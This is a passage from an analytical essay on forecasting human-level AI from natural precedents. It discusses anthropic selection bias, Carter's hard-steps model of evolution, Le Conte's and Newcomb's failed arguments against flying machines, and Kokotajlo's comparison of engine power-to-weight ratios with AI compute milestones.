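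Apes are weaker evidence because they are too closely related to us. Chimpanzees and humans had the same ancestors until about six million years ago, so any luck in the evolution of those ancestors' brains benefited both lines. Apes do show that the remaining gap between them and humans is fairly narrow. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study by Roth and Dicke that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other species.

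Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's or an elephant's brain was probably not extremely hard, but they add several qualifications. Octopus brains may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program beats people at chess and can do little else. Nervous systems may have evolved by luck in an ancestor that all these animals share. Eyes, similarly, evolved many times, but always using light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. No other living species has reached the human level, perhaps because the last stretch is hard, or perhaps because the first species to complete it took over the niche and drove its nearest rivals to extinction.

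### Hard steps

The dates of events in the history of life offer another way around the bias. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time that intelligence took to evolve on Earth, roughly five billion years, with the Sun's total lifetime of about ten billion. He saw no reason why evolution and the burning of a star should run on similar timescales, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically evolved much faster, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. Carter therefore favored the view that intelligence typically takes far longer than a star's lifetime. On this view, most planets never produce it, and the rare ones that do must do so before their star dies, often quite late.

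He supposed that the delay came from a few hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than the whole time available. If a step has a small constant chance λ of happening per year, its chance of happening within t years is about λt. For n such steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all by time t is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Among planets that complete all n steps within the habitable period T, the chance of having finished by time t is this expression divided by its value at T. Every λ cancels, leaving (t/T)ⁿ. On average, the mth step then comes at mT/(n + 1), so the last comes at nT/(n + 1) and T/(n + 1) remains afterward. The steps are evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others.

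The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this in *The Great Filter* (1998) with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare runs where all five open in time, the two easiest locks take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours and the last two take 0.24 each, with another 0.24 left at the end. Someone who saw only the successful runs could not tell the 10-hour lock from the 100-hour one.

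The dates therefore limit the number of hard steps but not the difficulty of each one. Carter first estimated that there were one or two. Later climate models gave complex life only about another billion years on Earth, which allows for more steps, and Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). If intelligence took 4.5 billion years out of a possible 5.6 billion, the chance of finishing that early is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ for n hard steps, which is about a fifth for seven steps and three in ten billion for a hundred. In this model, it is extremely unlikely that Earth passed hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have fallen within the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated.

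A step that happened early may still have been hard. Life left fossils 3.7 billion years ago, no more than 700 million years after the oceans formed, and *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) argues that a quick start is typical of planets like Earth. The paper also explains a problem with that inference. If the biosphere has 0.9 billion years left and intelligence needs as long to evolve as it did here, life had to begin by 2.8 billion years ago for intelligent observers to evolve at all. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start does not rule out life being rare.

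Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and intelligence. For each, they assumed an average waiting time between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10¹⁰ billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Before they used the dates of the transitions, these assumptions gave an 18 percent probability that the sequence had a better than 1 percent chance of finishing in Earth's lifetime. After they included the dates and corrected for the selection effect, the probability fell to 0.03 percent.

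Much of that result comes from the range of waiting times they started with, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. The dates are evidence against very fast transitions but cannot distinguish slow ones from extremely slow ones, so intelligence looks rarer the more a forecaster allows for extremely slow transitions. In a version with three transitions, they would have had to cap each waiting time at about 40 billion years to leave even a 10 percent probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance, and they consider that cap unrealistically low. Someone with biological reasons to think the transitions were of ordinary difficulty need not agree. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also report that adopting SIA reverses their conclusion.

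### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter could not think of a reason why an easy process would be so delayed, but they think geology explains the delay. People need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, which Earth has reliably had for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of its history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less. On this view, evolution produced each innovation fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

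Mills and colleagues must also explain why the supposed hard steps seem to have happened only once. One possibility is that other lines made the same innovation and died out without a trace. Algae and plants descend from a cell that took in a light-capturing bacterium more than a billion years ago, which biologists long regarded as a unique event. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species are known. If these species had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would recognise them as a second case. Another possibility is that the first success prevents later ones, for example because established organisms eat or outcompete newcomers. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have disproved hard steps.

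Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any one step might well have waited for the right conditions, but he objected that this alternative doesn't explain why the gaps between the major steps are roughly equal to one another and to the time Earth has left. That pattern follows from the hard-steps model and would otherwise be a coincidence. He added that the alternative also doesn't explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. The argument from equal gaps is weaker than it looks, because the model allows wide variation around the average and researchers have used even spacing to choose candidate steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) sides with the critics, saying that their objection blunts the impact of "grabby aliens", a related model by Hanson and others.

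Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, offers a compromise that keeps the hard steps but adds periods when the next one cannot happen because the planet is still changing. With n hard steps, a habitable period of length T and delays totalling Δ, the average date of the last step is (nT + Δ)/(n + 1). If the habitable period is 5.7 billion years and humans arrived four fifths of the way through, the original model fits four steps best. Delays of 1.5 billion years reduce the best fit to between two and three. Watson's candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that makes humans technological.

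Telescope observations may eventually settle the question. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas Watson expects almost none. Because some lifeless processes also produce oxygen, Watson recommends looking for methane in the same atmosphere as well.

How much nature's luck matters to engineers depends on which steps required it. Someone building an intelligent machine doesn't have to invent photosynthesis or the complex cell, so the machine would be no harder to build even if both evolved through extraordinary luck. Luck in the evolution of nervous systems or human thought would be stronger evidence that the machine is hard to build. Luck in the origin of life would matter more to someone trying to build a living cell from scratch.

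### The worked example with the bias included

In the earlier example, a task needed 10ᴰ trials, with D anywhere from 0 to 60, and people could manage 10²⁰ trials. Evolution's success within 10⁴⁰ trials raised people's chance of success from one third to one half. Now suppose the universe has 10ᵖ planets with life and each gets 10⁴⁰ trials. When D is above 40, a single planet succeeds with a probability of about 10^(40−D), but at least one planet probably succeeds if D is below 40 + p.

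Under SSA, the existence of intelligent beings therefore rules out only values of D above 40 + p, and people's chance becomes 20/(40 + p). Once p reaches 20, the precedent rules out nothing. Under SIA, each value of D is weighted in proportion to the number of planets that succeed, so values much above 40 get almost no weight however many planets there are.

| Assumption | Chance that people can do it |
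|---|---|
| No precedent | 33% |
| Precedent, bias ignored | 50% |
| SSA, one planet with life | About 50% |
| SSA, 10¹⁰ planets | About 40% |
| SSA, 10²⁰ planets or more | 33% |
| SIA, any number of planets | About 50% |
| A task observers do not depend on, such as flight | About 50% |

In every row, people's chance of success is half the forecaster's confidence that evolution did not need unusual luck (D no higher than 40). With 10²⁰ planets and SSA, that confidence is two thirds. If the evidence from octopuses and crows raises it to 80 percent, people's chance rises from 33 to 40 percent.

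These figures leave out the timing, which could change them far more. If evolution made its 10⁴⁰ trials at a steady rate and each was equally likely to succeed, a task that needed only 10²⁰ trials would have been finished almost as soon as life began. Intelligence took about four billion years. On Carter's reading, this means D is close to 40 or higher, and people limited to 10²⁰ trials of the same kind would have almost no chance. If Mills and colleagues are right, most of those years were spent waiting for oxygen and are weak evidence of how long the search took. Even so, another 400 million years passed between the arrival of breathable air and the first humans, which would also be a long search under the steady-rate model.

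## Taking animal limits for engineering limits in the case against flying machines

Before the Wrights flew, several respected writers cited birds as evidence that people never would. They assumed that engineers could not go beyond what evolution had done, whereas Moravec and Chalmers later argued that engineers should be able to match it. Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, made an unusually explicit version of the argument against flight in 1888.

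### Le Conte's fifty pounds

Le Conte started from what is now called the square-cube law. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its weight rises eightfold, because weight depends on volume, but the strength of its muscles and bones rises only fourfold, because strength depends on cross-sectional area. Flying therefore gets harder as animals get bigger, and above some weight it becomes impossible. Le Conte put that weight at about 50 pounds (23 kilograms), a little more than the heaviest flying birds usually weigh.

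The rest of the argument, which newspapers reprinted from Popular Science's *A Flying Machine*, runs roughly as follows:

1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly. Natural selection has worked on flight for ages and has not got past this limit.
2. A bird is a far better flying machine than any that people can hope to build, so no machine heavier than 50 pounds can fly either.
3. A flying machine with its fuel and pilot must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds.
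4. A machine that raises, sustains and propels itself is therefore physically impossible.

The pilot's weight was a large part of the problem. Le Conte pointed out that a bird's "directing engineer" is its brain, which weighs perhaps an ounce, while a flying machine has to carry a person of 150 pounds.

Le Conte's conclusion follows from his premises, so the Wrights' flight showed that at least one premise was false. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute quotes a weight of 338.61 kilograms for their machine, or about 747 pounds, which is almost fifteen times Le Conte's limit. Le Conte correctly predicted that the machine would weigh more than 300 pounds, but he was wrong that nothing so heavy could fly.

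The first premise was doubtful too. Le Conte assumed that the heaviest flyers he knew of were the heaviest possible. In 1975 palaeontologists described *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct pterosaur from Texas with wings about ten metres across. Estimates of its weight vary widely, but a common one is 200 to 250 kilograms, or 440 to 550 pounds. If that estimate is right, and if the animal flew, as most specialists think, evolution had already produced a flyer heavier than the lightest machine Le Conte thought could be built.

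The second premise weakened the argument most because it treats "better" as a single quantity. A bird may be better than any machine at steering, landing and repairing itself, yet produce less power or have a less suitable wing. Its maximum weight depends on whichever part reaches its limit first, and a machine that improves on that part can be heavier than any bird even if it is worse in every other way.

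Le Conte himself withdrew his argument in 1894 and gave two reasons. First, a bird's wing has to provide both lift and thrust, because the bird's four-limbed ancestors had only one pair of limbs to spare for flying. Builders can use a fixed wing for lift and a propeller for thrust, and design each for its own job. Second, an engine can burn fuel faster than muscle can.

The idea of separating lift from propulsion was already decades old when Le Conte declared flying machines impossible in 1888. In *Aeroplanes* (June 1892), the engineer Octave Chanute dated the first proposal for fixed planes and a screw propeller to 1842. He added that the idea of getting lift from a fixed surface "is not obvious", although anyone could watch birds soar without flapping.

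The aircraft *Gossamer Albatross*, powered only by its pilot's legs, shows how much difference the first correction makes. The cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled it across the English Channel in 1979. With Allen on board it weighed about 215 pounds, more than four times Le Conte's 50-pound limit. It could fly because it had a very light fixed wing almost 30 metres across and a separate propeller. Le Conte's limit therefore applied, at best, to animals built like modern birds, not to all muscle-powered flight.

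### Newcomb's flying buttons

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), used the square-cube law more directly. He imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large in every dimension. The larger has eight times the weight but only four times the wing surface, so it is at a disadvantage. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed. He expected that a watchmaker would build it and that it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect". He thought animals confirmed this, since most flyers are small insects and the largest, the condor, reportedly has trouble flying after a large meal.

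By then a much larger machine had already flown. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unpiloted steam-powered model about a kilometre over the Potomac River. Its wingspan was more than four metres.

Newcomb developed the argument in The Independent on 22 October 1903 (the date given in *They Wouldn't Believe*) and reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). In this version, an inventor builds a machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry one button around a room, then doubles its size. Newcomb reasoned that the total weight of machine and buttons can only quadruple, because the wings have only four times the surface. He thought the new machine might carry two or three buttons.

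His own rule implies a stricter limit than that. If the first machine weighs m and a button weighs b, a machine of double the size can support 4(m + b) but weighs 8m. That leaves 4b − 4m for buttons, so it can carry a load only if the original machine weighed less than its button. To carry two buttons, the original would have to weigh half as much as one button.

The mistake is that Newcomb kept the speed the same. The lift on a wing is

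L = ½ ρ v² S C,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine needs to fly only √2, or about 1.41, times as fast to support eight times the weight. It can then carry eight buttons. This takes more power, because power is drag multiplied by speed, and for a given shape and angle drag is a roughly fixed fraction of lift.

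| | Original | Doubled, same speed | Doubled, 1.41 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing area | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight with a full set of buttons | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Lift | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Power needed | 1 | 4, but it cannot fly | 11.3 |

Newcomb knew about the effect of speed but did not use it when he discussed the buttons. Earlier in the same chapter, he explained that a slightly tilted plane can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough, and that a plane ten feet square would need a speed of no more than a few hundred feet per second to carry a man.

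What the square-cube law does establish is that a bigger flyer of the same shape needs more power per pound. Suppose every dimension grows by a factor k. Weight grows as k³ and wing area as k², so the necessary speed grows as √k, and the power needed for each pound of weight grows as √k too. Since k is the cube root of the weight, power per pound has to grow as the sixth root of the weight. (This ignores the strength of the wings and small changes in how air flows round larger bodies.)

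For a given shape, the power per pound needed to fly grows only as the sixth root of weight. If birds of a certain design can weigh at most 50 pounds, a machine of the same shape with twice the power per pound could weigh 2⁶, or 64, times as much, which is 3,200 pounds. The machine would need only about 57 percent more power per pound than the bird to match the weight of the Wrights' aircraft. With half the bird's power per pound, the limit would fall to about three quarters of a pound. Le Conte and Newcomb were therefore right that a given kind of engine sets a weight limit, but a modest improvement in the engine raises that limit a lot.

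Wings also have to be strong enough. Doubling a machine's size doubles the stress in its wings, so an exact enlargement eventually breaks. In 1901 Newcomb wrote that a man might fly if someone found a metal of which a sheet twenty metres square and one millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board, weigh no more than a ton and be strong enough for a light engine. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh about 1.1 tonnes, close to his limit, but no metal that thin is as stiff as a board. The Wrights did without such a metal. They stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced one wing against another with struts and wires. Their wing area was 47.3 square metres, according to the figures Chanute quotes, less than an eighth of the area of Newcomb's sheet.

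Newcomb's own terms allowed builders to change the design in this way. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had objected that builders could avoid the law by, in effect, combining many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed, and said that his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". He wrote that ten thousand machines that could each carry a button might together lift a man, but that he could not see how to combine their forces. Once he had conceded that the law limits only exact enlargements, he had no general proof left, only his doubt that anyone would find a better shape.

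He also noticed that the same geometry favours large ships and balloons. If a steamship doubles in every dimension, its buoyancy and weight both rise eightfold, while the water's resistance at a given speed rises only fourfold. He therefore thought airships more promising than aeroplanes. Whether the square-cube law helps or hurts a large machine depends on whether the useful quantity grows with volume or with area.

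Newcomb's remaining objections rested on assumptions about how a machine would have to work. He asked how a pilot could stop, since a machine that needs speed to stay up must fall "a dead mass" once it loses that speed. But an aeroplane can keep its speed with the engine off by gliding downwards, and Otto Lilienthal had made many glides without an engine in Germany in the 1890s. Newcomb also considered only steam and electricity as sources of power, although petrol engines were already driving cars.

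Newcomb limited his conclusion to known materials and known forms of force. He allowed that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way of reversing gravity, might change it. The Wrights needed neither, and had already flown 24 miles by the time the book appeared in 1906. The public was slow to believe this, and *They Wouldn't Believe* partly blames scientists such as Newcomb, whose explanations made people reluctant to accept reports about two bicycle mechanics. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled that Newcomb had dismissed the heavier-than-air machine as "a mechanical absurdity" only a few years before.

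### One to ten million years

In October 1903 Langley's assistant Charles Manly tried to fly a full-sized version of Langley's machine, and it fell straight into the Potomac. The New York Times responded with an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer tried to estimate from evolution how long it would take to achieve flight, and did not claim that it was impossible.

The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. The writer expected a machine to take much longer because it is passive, while living matter assists its own development, and a bird that feels the need to fly "keeps on trying until it can fly as well as it needs to". The writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics working together might build a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". Pessimists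 Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* puts the Wrights' first flight nine weeks after the editorial.

Both ends of the forecast are a thousand times the figures for birds, and the editorial gives no reason for that factor. The figures for birds are also far too small. Flight probably took millions of years to evolve, and if the true figure were ten million, the same method would predict flying machines in ten billion years. A more accurate figure for birds would have made the forecast less accurate, so the method itself is at fault.

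The false premise is that a machine has to develop as a species does, only more slowly because it cannot try. Birds do not evolve by trying, since a bird's efforts do not give its chicks better wings, but an aircraft's builders do try, and they can keep what they learn from each failure. They can also test designs quickly, as the Wrights did in the autumn of 1901, when they tested up to 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel within about two months. A bird that breeds once a year needs 200 years for 200 generations, although natural selection tests many variants in each generation.

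This is the upper-bound argument about AI in reverse: the editorial writer took evolution's time as a lower bound on the time engineers need.

The editorial contains one better argument. Workshops never build a machine exactly to its designer's calculations, and the writer thought that a flying machine would tolerate much less error than other machines. Nature, however, corrects its errors over generations. The concern was reasonable, but the solution was a pilot who could correct errors in the air. Wilbur Wright had said in 1901, in a passage quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines, and that the remaining problem was "inability to balance and steer." Tom Crouch, a historian of flight, similarly notes in *Invention & Technology* that Langley's engine produced four times as much power as the Wrights' for about the same weight, but his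 aircraft still did not fly.

### Which limits a machine shares with an animal

Some limits on animals do apply to machines. Anything heavier than air that hovers must push air downwards, and for an ideal rotor or pair of wings the least power this takes is

P = √(W³ / 2ρA),

where W is the weight, ρ the density of the air and A the area that the wings or rotor sweep. The formula contains nothing about muscle, feathers or steel. Hovering with a weight of 100 kilograms and a swept area of 10 square metres takes at least 6.2 kilowatts near sea level, whether an animal or a helicopter does it. If no hummingbird does better than the formula allows, no helicopter with the same weight and area will either.

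Even here, only the relation between the quantities is fixed. With a swept area of 1,000 square metres, the same weight needs only about 620 watts, which a strong cyclist can produce for a short time. In 2013 a Canadian team used four enormous rotors to keep a pedal-powered helicopter in the air for 64 seconds. No animal could grow and live with such rotors, so someone who looked only at animals would have greatly underestimated the limit on muscle-powered hovering.

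For any natural limit, then, a forecaster needs to know its cause. The limits on bird flight have several.

| What limits a flying animal | Does it limit a machine? |
|---|---|
| It must push air down to stay up | Yes |
| Its weight grows faster than its wing area | Yes for exact enlargements, but builders can change the speed and the shape |
| It consists of bone, muscle and feathers | No; builders can use wood, wire, steel and aluminium |
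| It inherited four limbs and needs two for legs | No; a machine can have fixed wings and a propeller |
| Its lungs and blood limit how fast it burns food | No; engines burn fuel faster |
| It must also feed, breed, escape predators and take off unaided | No; people supply the fuel, build new machines and lay launching rails |

Le Conte and Newcomb had good evidence that large birds face a limit, but they attributed it to the first of these causes alone when a combination was responsible. The absence of heavier birds does not show which cause is responsible. To find out, someone has to calculate what the physics allows or build something that lacks the other constraints, as the makers of the *Gossamer Albatross* did.

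Trees are a good test of the distinction because their height limit also depends partly on physics. The tallest known tree, a coast redwood in California, is about 116 metres high, and botanists have estimated that the species could reach at most 122 to 130 metres. Water evaporating from the leaves pulls more water up through narrow tubes in the wood. The pull has to increase by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of height, plus some extra to overcome friction. Near the top of a very tall tree, the tension is so great that leaves grow poorly and air bubbles may break the column of water.

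Raising water to a given height takes the same minimum energy in a tree as in a building, but the maximum height of trees does not limit buildings. A redwood pulls its water from the top, through wood, using evaporation, whereas the Burj Khalifa in Dubai has pumps that push water up from below in stages. The Burj Khalifa has plumbing even though it is 828 metres high and raising one kilogram of water to the top takes at least 8,100 joules by any method. Someone reasoning as Le Conte did could wrongly conclude that no building much over 130 metres can have running water on its top floors, because trees have competed for light for hundreds of millions of years and are a marvellously economical way of raising water.

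People can also make the reverse mistake of taking an engineering limit for a natural one. A suction pump at the top of a pipe cannot raise water more than about ten metres, because it only removes air and the atmosphere pushes the water up. An engineer who took that for a limit on all ways of raising water would conclude that tall trees cannot exist. In the fine tubes of a redwood, water molecules hold together well enough for the tree to pull water more than ten times as high.

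## Matching nature's figures as a way to date an invention

Le Conte treated the weight of the heaviest birds as an upper limit for flying machines. Other writers have used birds' power-to-weight ratio as a target for engineers, and would expect flight soon after engines matched it.

An anonymous subscriber proposed the measurement in May 1853, in the letter that makes up most of Scientific American's *Flying*. The subscriber wanted naturalists to work out the ratio between a bird's weight and its "volant strength", the power it uses to fly. Engineers could then calculate the weight and power of any planned flying ship and put it to "this test provided by nature". A machine with less power for its weight than a bird would "inevitably fail to sustain itself in the air", and the subscriber hoped that knowing this would end many baseless projects. The editor added that a machine must also keep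 its power up, so naturalists should compare the bird's food with the machine's fuel.

The subscriber was wrong about machines that fall short of birds. Octave Chanute later estimated that a flying pigeon carries about 77 pounds for each horsepower it uses. The pedal-powered *Gossamer Albatross* weighed 215 pounds and needed about a third of a horsepower, or one horsepower for every 650 pounds, which is about an eighth of the pigeon's power per pound. Even if the subscriber had been right, a forecaster who wants a date would need a different claim, that flight comes soon after engines match birds.

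### The same argument about planes and brains

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made that claim in January 2021, in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay about the imaginary sceptic of flying machines. In the essay, the sceptic argues with an optimist twice, once about flight in the late 1800s and once about AI. Kokotajlo called the optimist Shorty, for expecting a short wait, and the sceptic Longs. The AI version concerns artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are the network's parameters.

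| | Flying machines, late 1800s | AI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty's precedent | Birds fly by pushing air with wings, so a winged machine can too | Brains are giant neural networks, so a giant artificial one can reach human level |
| Differences that Longs points out | Birds flap; airflow through the feathers may matter; birds regrow damaged parts | Brains seem to learn by a different rule; chemistry inside the cells may matter; brains reorganise after damage |
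| Shorty's key variables | Engine power and engine weight | Network size and training time |
| Shorty's milestone | Engines match bird muscle in power for their weight | Enough computing to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime |
| Longs's reply | Nobody knows how birds soar or keep their balance | Nobody knows how brains learn from so little data |

In both versions, Shorty admits that engineers will still have details to work out after the milestone, but expects this to take a few years at most. Longs replies that evolution got the details right only through an enormous search, and that people may need one too.

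Kokotajlo thinks the data prove Shorty right about flight. He guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he had any figures. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for many more engines. The resulting graph shows flight beginning at about the time engines matched birds. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who would invent the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

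The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the engine might be half of that. The line for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo argues that the graph would look much the same if the figure for birds were wrong by a factor of two, which is fair if he is only trying to identify the right decade.

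### Surplus power and crude designs

Kokotajlo expects success soon after the milestone because he thinks more of the key variable makes the design problem easier. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, builders could have used very simple and wasteful designs, and somebody would have flown even without the Wrights' insights. If a brain-sized network trained for a human lifetime isn't enough, researchers can try one ten times as large, train it ten times as long, and repeat.

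He claims that the search for a working design gets easier as the key variable grows, because more designs work when power is plentiful and people need fewer attempts to find one. He does not claim that adding power would make a bad design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have failed with any engine.

Kokotajlo's example of a crude aircraft is flawed, however. It is a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight slung low, which was supposed to make it stable. Placing the weight low does not keep the craft upright, because the rotors' thrust tilts along with the body. Kokotajlo later conceded this but kept his general point. Modern drones partly support that point. They have plain frames and enough power to fly without wings, but they stay level only because sensors and a processor keep correcting their balance.

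### What a complicated brain is evidence of

Kokotajlo's second argument, which does not depend on the engine data, is that brains would look intricate, mysterious and efficient even if a simple design would work. He is responding to people who often reason that human-level AI must be a long way off because brains have these traits.

Even if a plain network ten times the size of a brain would be enough, there are good reasons why evolution would not have produced one. Big brains already require a lot of energy and a long, risky childhood, and one that large would also make its owner less mobile and be even harder to give birth to. It was better to build in some behaviour as instinct. Refinements added little burden, since selection was already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations. An animal with a clever but blank brain might also have no interest in reproducing,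 so much of the brain's structure may serve to give the animal the right goals.

Birds were just as puzzling when people learned to fly. Observers had watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon without flapping, but few realised that rising air held the birds up. Aircraft builders didn't have to solve every such puzzle first.

Complexity is evidence that a task is hard only if it is more likely when the task is hard than when it is easy. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that a simple design for human-level AI exists, and assumes that the brain is certain to be complicated if no such design exists and 99 percent likely to be if one does. Seeing a complicated brain then lowers the chance of a simple design from 50 percent to 49.7. If evolution would have settled on the simple design one time in five, the chance falls to 44 percent, which is still a small change. Kokotajlo calls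 the evidence "almost zero", which is right only if evolution nearly always makes things complicated. He gives reasons to expect this but no count of cases. The brain's complexity is also no evidence that a simple design exists.

### When a missing property is a sound objection

A sceptic can still point to something that brains have and machines lack. Kokotajlo argues that the sceptic must then show both that this property is probably necessary for the task and that engineers will not work it out fairly soon after they pass nature on the key variables.

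His worked example is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. People learn from far less data than machines do, and this ability is important to them, but that doesn't show that AI needs it too. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would probably die, yet aeroplanes are useful. A better argument would begin with the work AI would have to do to transform the world, such as running companies or designing new chips. A slow learner might make many expensive mistakes at such work, and its skills might be out of date by the time it had them. That would meet the first condition. For the second, the sceptic could say that researchers have tried for decades to close the gap, and that larger networks learn from less data but still need more than people do.

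Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it, partly because he had not checked its claims and thought some of them were false. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would need to be as energy-efficient as birds, or that flight control would take very long to master. Energy efficiency turned out not to be necessary enough, nor control difficult enough, to delay aircraft for long.

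### Engines in 1894 and balance in 1901

A reader in 1894 could have tested Shorty's forecast, because Chanute had collected most of the figures. In the table, a lower number means less weight for the same power.

| Source of power | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Lightest electric motors in use, 1890 | 130 |
| Lightest gas engines in use, 1890 | 88 |
| Lightest steam engines in use, 1890 | 60 |
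| Bird muscle in ordinary flight | 20 |
| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1903 | about 15 |
| Lawrence Hargrave's experimental steam engine, by 1894 | 10.7 |
| Hiram Maxim's experimental steam engine, by 1894 | 8 |
| Bird muscle in a short burst, while rising | 5 to 6 |
| Langley's petrol engine, 1903 | about 4 |

On these figures, engines overtook the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle in ordinary flight between 1890 and 1894. The Wrights flew at least nine years later, with an engine that weighed almost twice as much for its power as Maxim's. If the standard is a bird's short burst of power, only Langley's engine had reached it by 1903, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac. Kokotajlo is roughly right about the decade, but the few years that Shorty allowed for working out the details look too few.

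Chanute did not think engines had to match birds. He estimated how many pounds each kind of machine could carry per horsepower, and multiplied this by the share of the weight left for the engine.

| Kind of machine | Pounds carried per horsepower | Share left for the engine | Heaviest engine that would do, pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting screws, as in a helicopter | 45 | 1/3 | 15 |
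| Flapping wings | 100 | 1/4 | 25 |
| Fixed wings | 100 | 1/2 | 50 |

A fixed-wing machine could therefore stay up with an engine that weighed two and a half times as much per horsepower as bird muscle, while a helicopter needed one that weighed less per horsepower than muscle. Chanute warned that taking off would need more power than level flight, and he spoke of success with engines of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower. His estimate for fixed wings was also optimistic, since the Wrights' aircraft carried only about 62 pounds per horsepower. But how light an engine had to be for its power still depended on the aircraft's design, so builders could not find the figure by measuring a bird.

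Engines mattered a great deal. The Wrights used about 12 horsepower. A steam engine of that power built with 1890 technology would have weighed 720 pounds, almost as much as their whole aircraft. With that engine, the aircraft could not have taken off, however skilled the Wrights were at balancing it.

By 1894, however, Chanute thought the hardest remaining problem was balance rather than the engine. He divided the problem of flight into ten parts: the resistance of the air, the motor, the means of propulsion, the type of machine, the area of its wings, materials, balance, steering, taking off and landing. He thought steam engines were now light enough "to make a beginning", but a lack of balance had caused almost every practical failure he reviewed. He advised inventors to learn balance on gliders, with the wind as their motor, and to add an engine afterwards.

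Wilbur Wright took the same view in a 1901 lecture quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, and he blamed the delay on lack of practice. Otto Lilienthal had spent only about five hours gliding in five years. The brothers hoped to practise by the hour in a glider tethered in a steady wind, but in 1900 they managed only about two minutes. They controlled their gliders by twisting the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other. They worked out this method before they had an engine, so it did not depend on surplus power.

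Wilbur was too confident about wings, which he had listed as more or less solved. In the same lecture he reported that the 1901 glider produced barely a third of the lift he and Orville had calculated. He traced the shortfall to a wind gauge that read too high and to errors in the published tables of air pressure. The brothers ran wind-tunnel tests that autumn largely to get better figures.

Someone who objected in 1894 that nobody could balance a flying machine would have met Kokotajlo's first condition, because balance was necessary, but failed the second, because the Wrights solved it within a decade. The objector would still have been right that engine figures alone could not date the first flight, since an aircraft cannot fly until everything it needs is ready. The engine trend gives an earliest date for a given design, and the forecaster has to estimate separately how long balance,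 wings and the other requirements will take.

### One variable and one case

Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence about AI. He would like someone to study more cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. He says that if flight proved typical of such cases, this would be strong evidence that human-level AI is near.

Hindsight further weakens the evidence from a single case. Someone who knows that flight came in 1903 can search all ten of Chanute's problems for a quantity that reached some natural level at about the right time. If each has a 10 percent chance of doing so by coincidence, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. For a single variable chosen in advance, the chance is 10 percent. Kokotajlo chose his variable before he collected the data but more than a century after the event. The subscriber of 1853 provides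 better evidence, because he picked the same ratio fifty years before anyone flew. But others who wrote before 1903 picked differently. The subscriber's editor added fuel, Newcomb wanted a stiffer metal, and Wilbur Wright thought balance was all that mattered.

Even if engine power did determine the decade of the first powered flight, the same kind of rule may fail for other inventions. A forecaster who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely should expect the rule to work half the time. Counting flight as one success raises that to two thirds. Fusion may be a case where the rule fails, since experimental reactors run hotter than the centre of the Sun and still supply no electricity.

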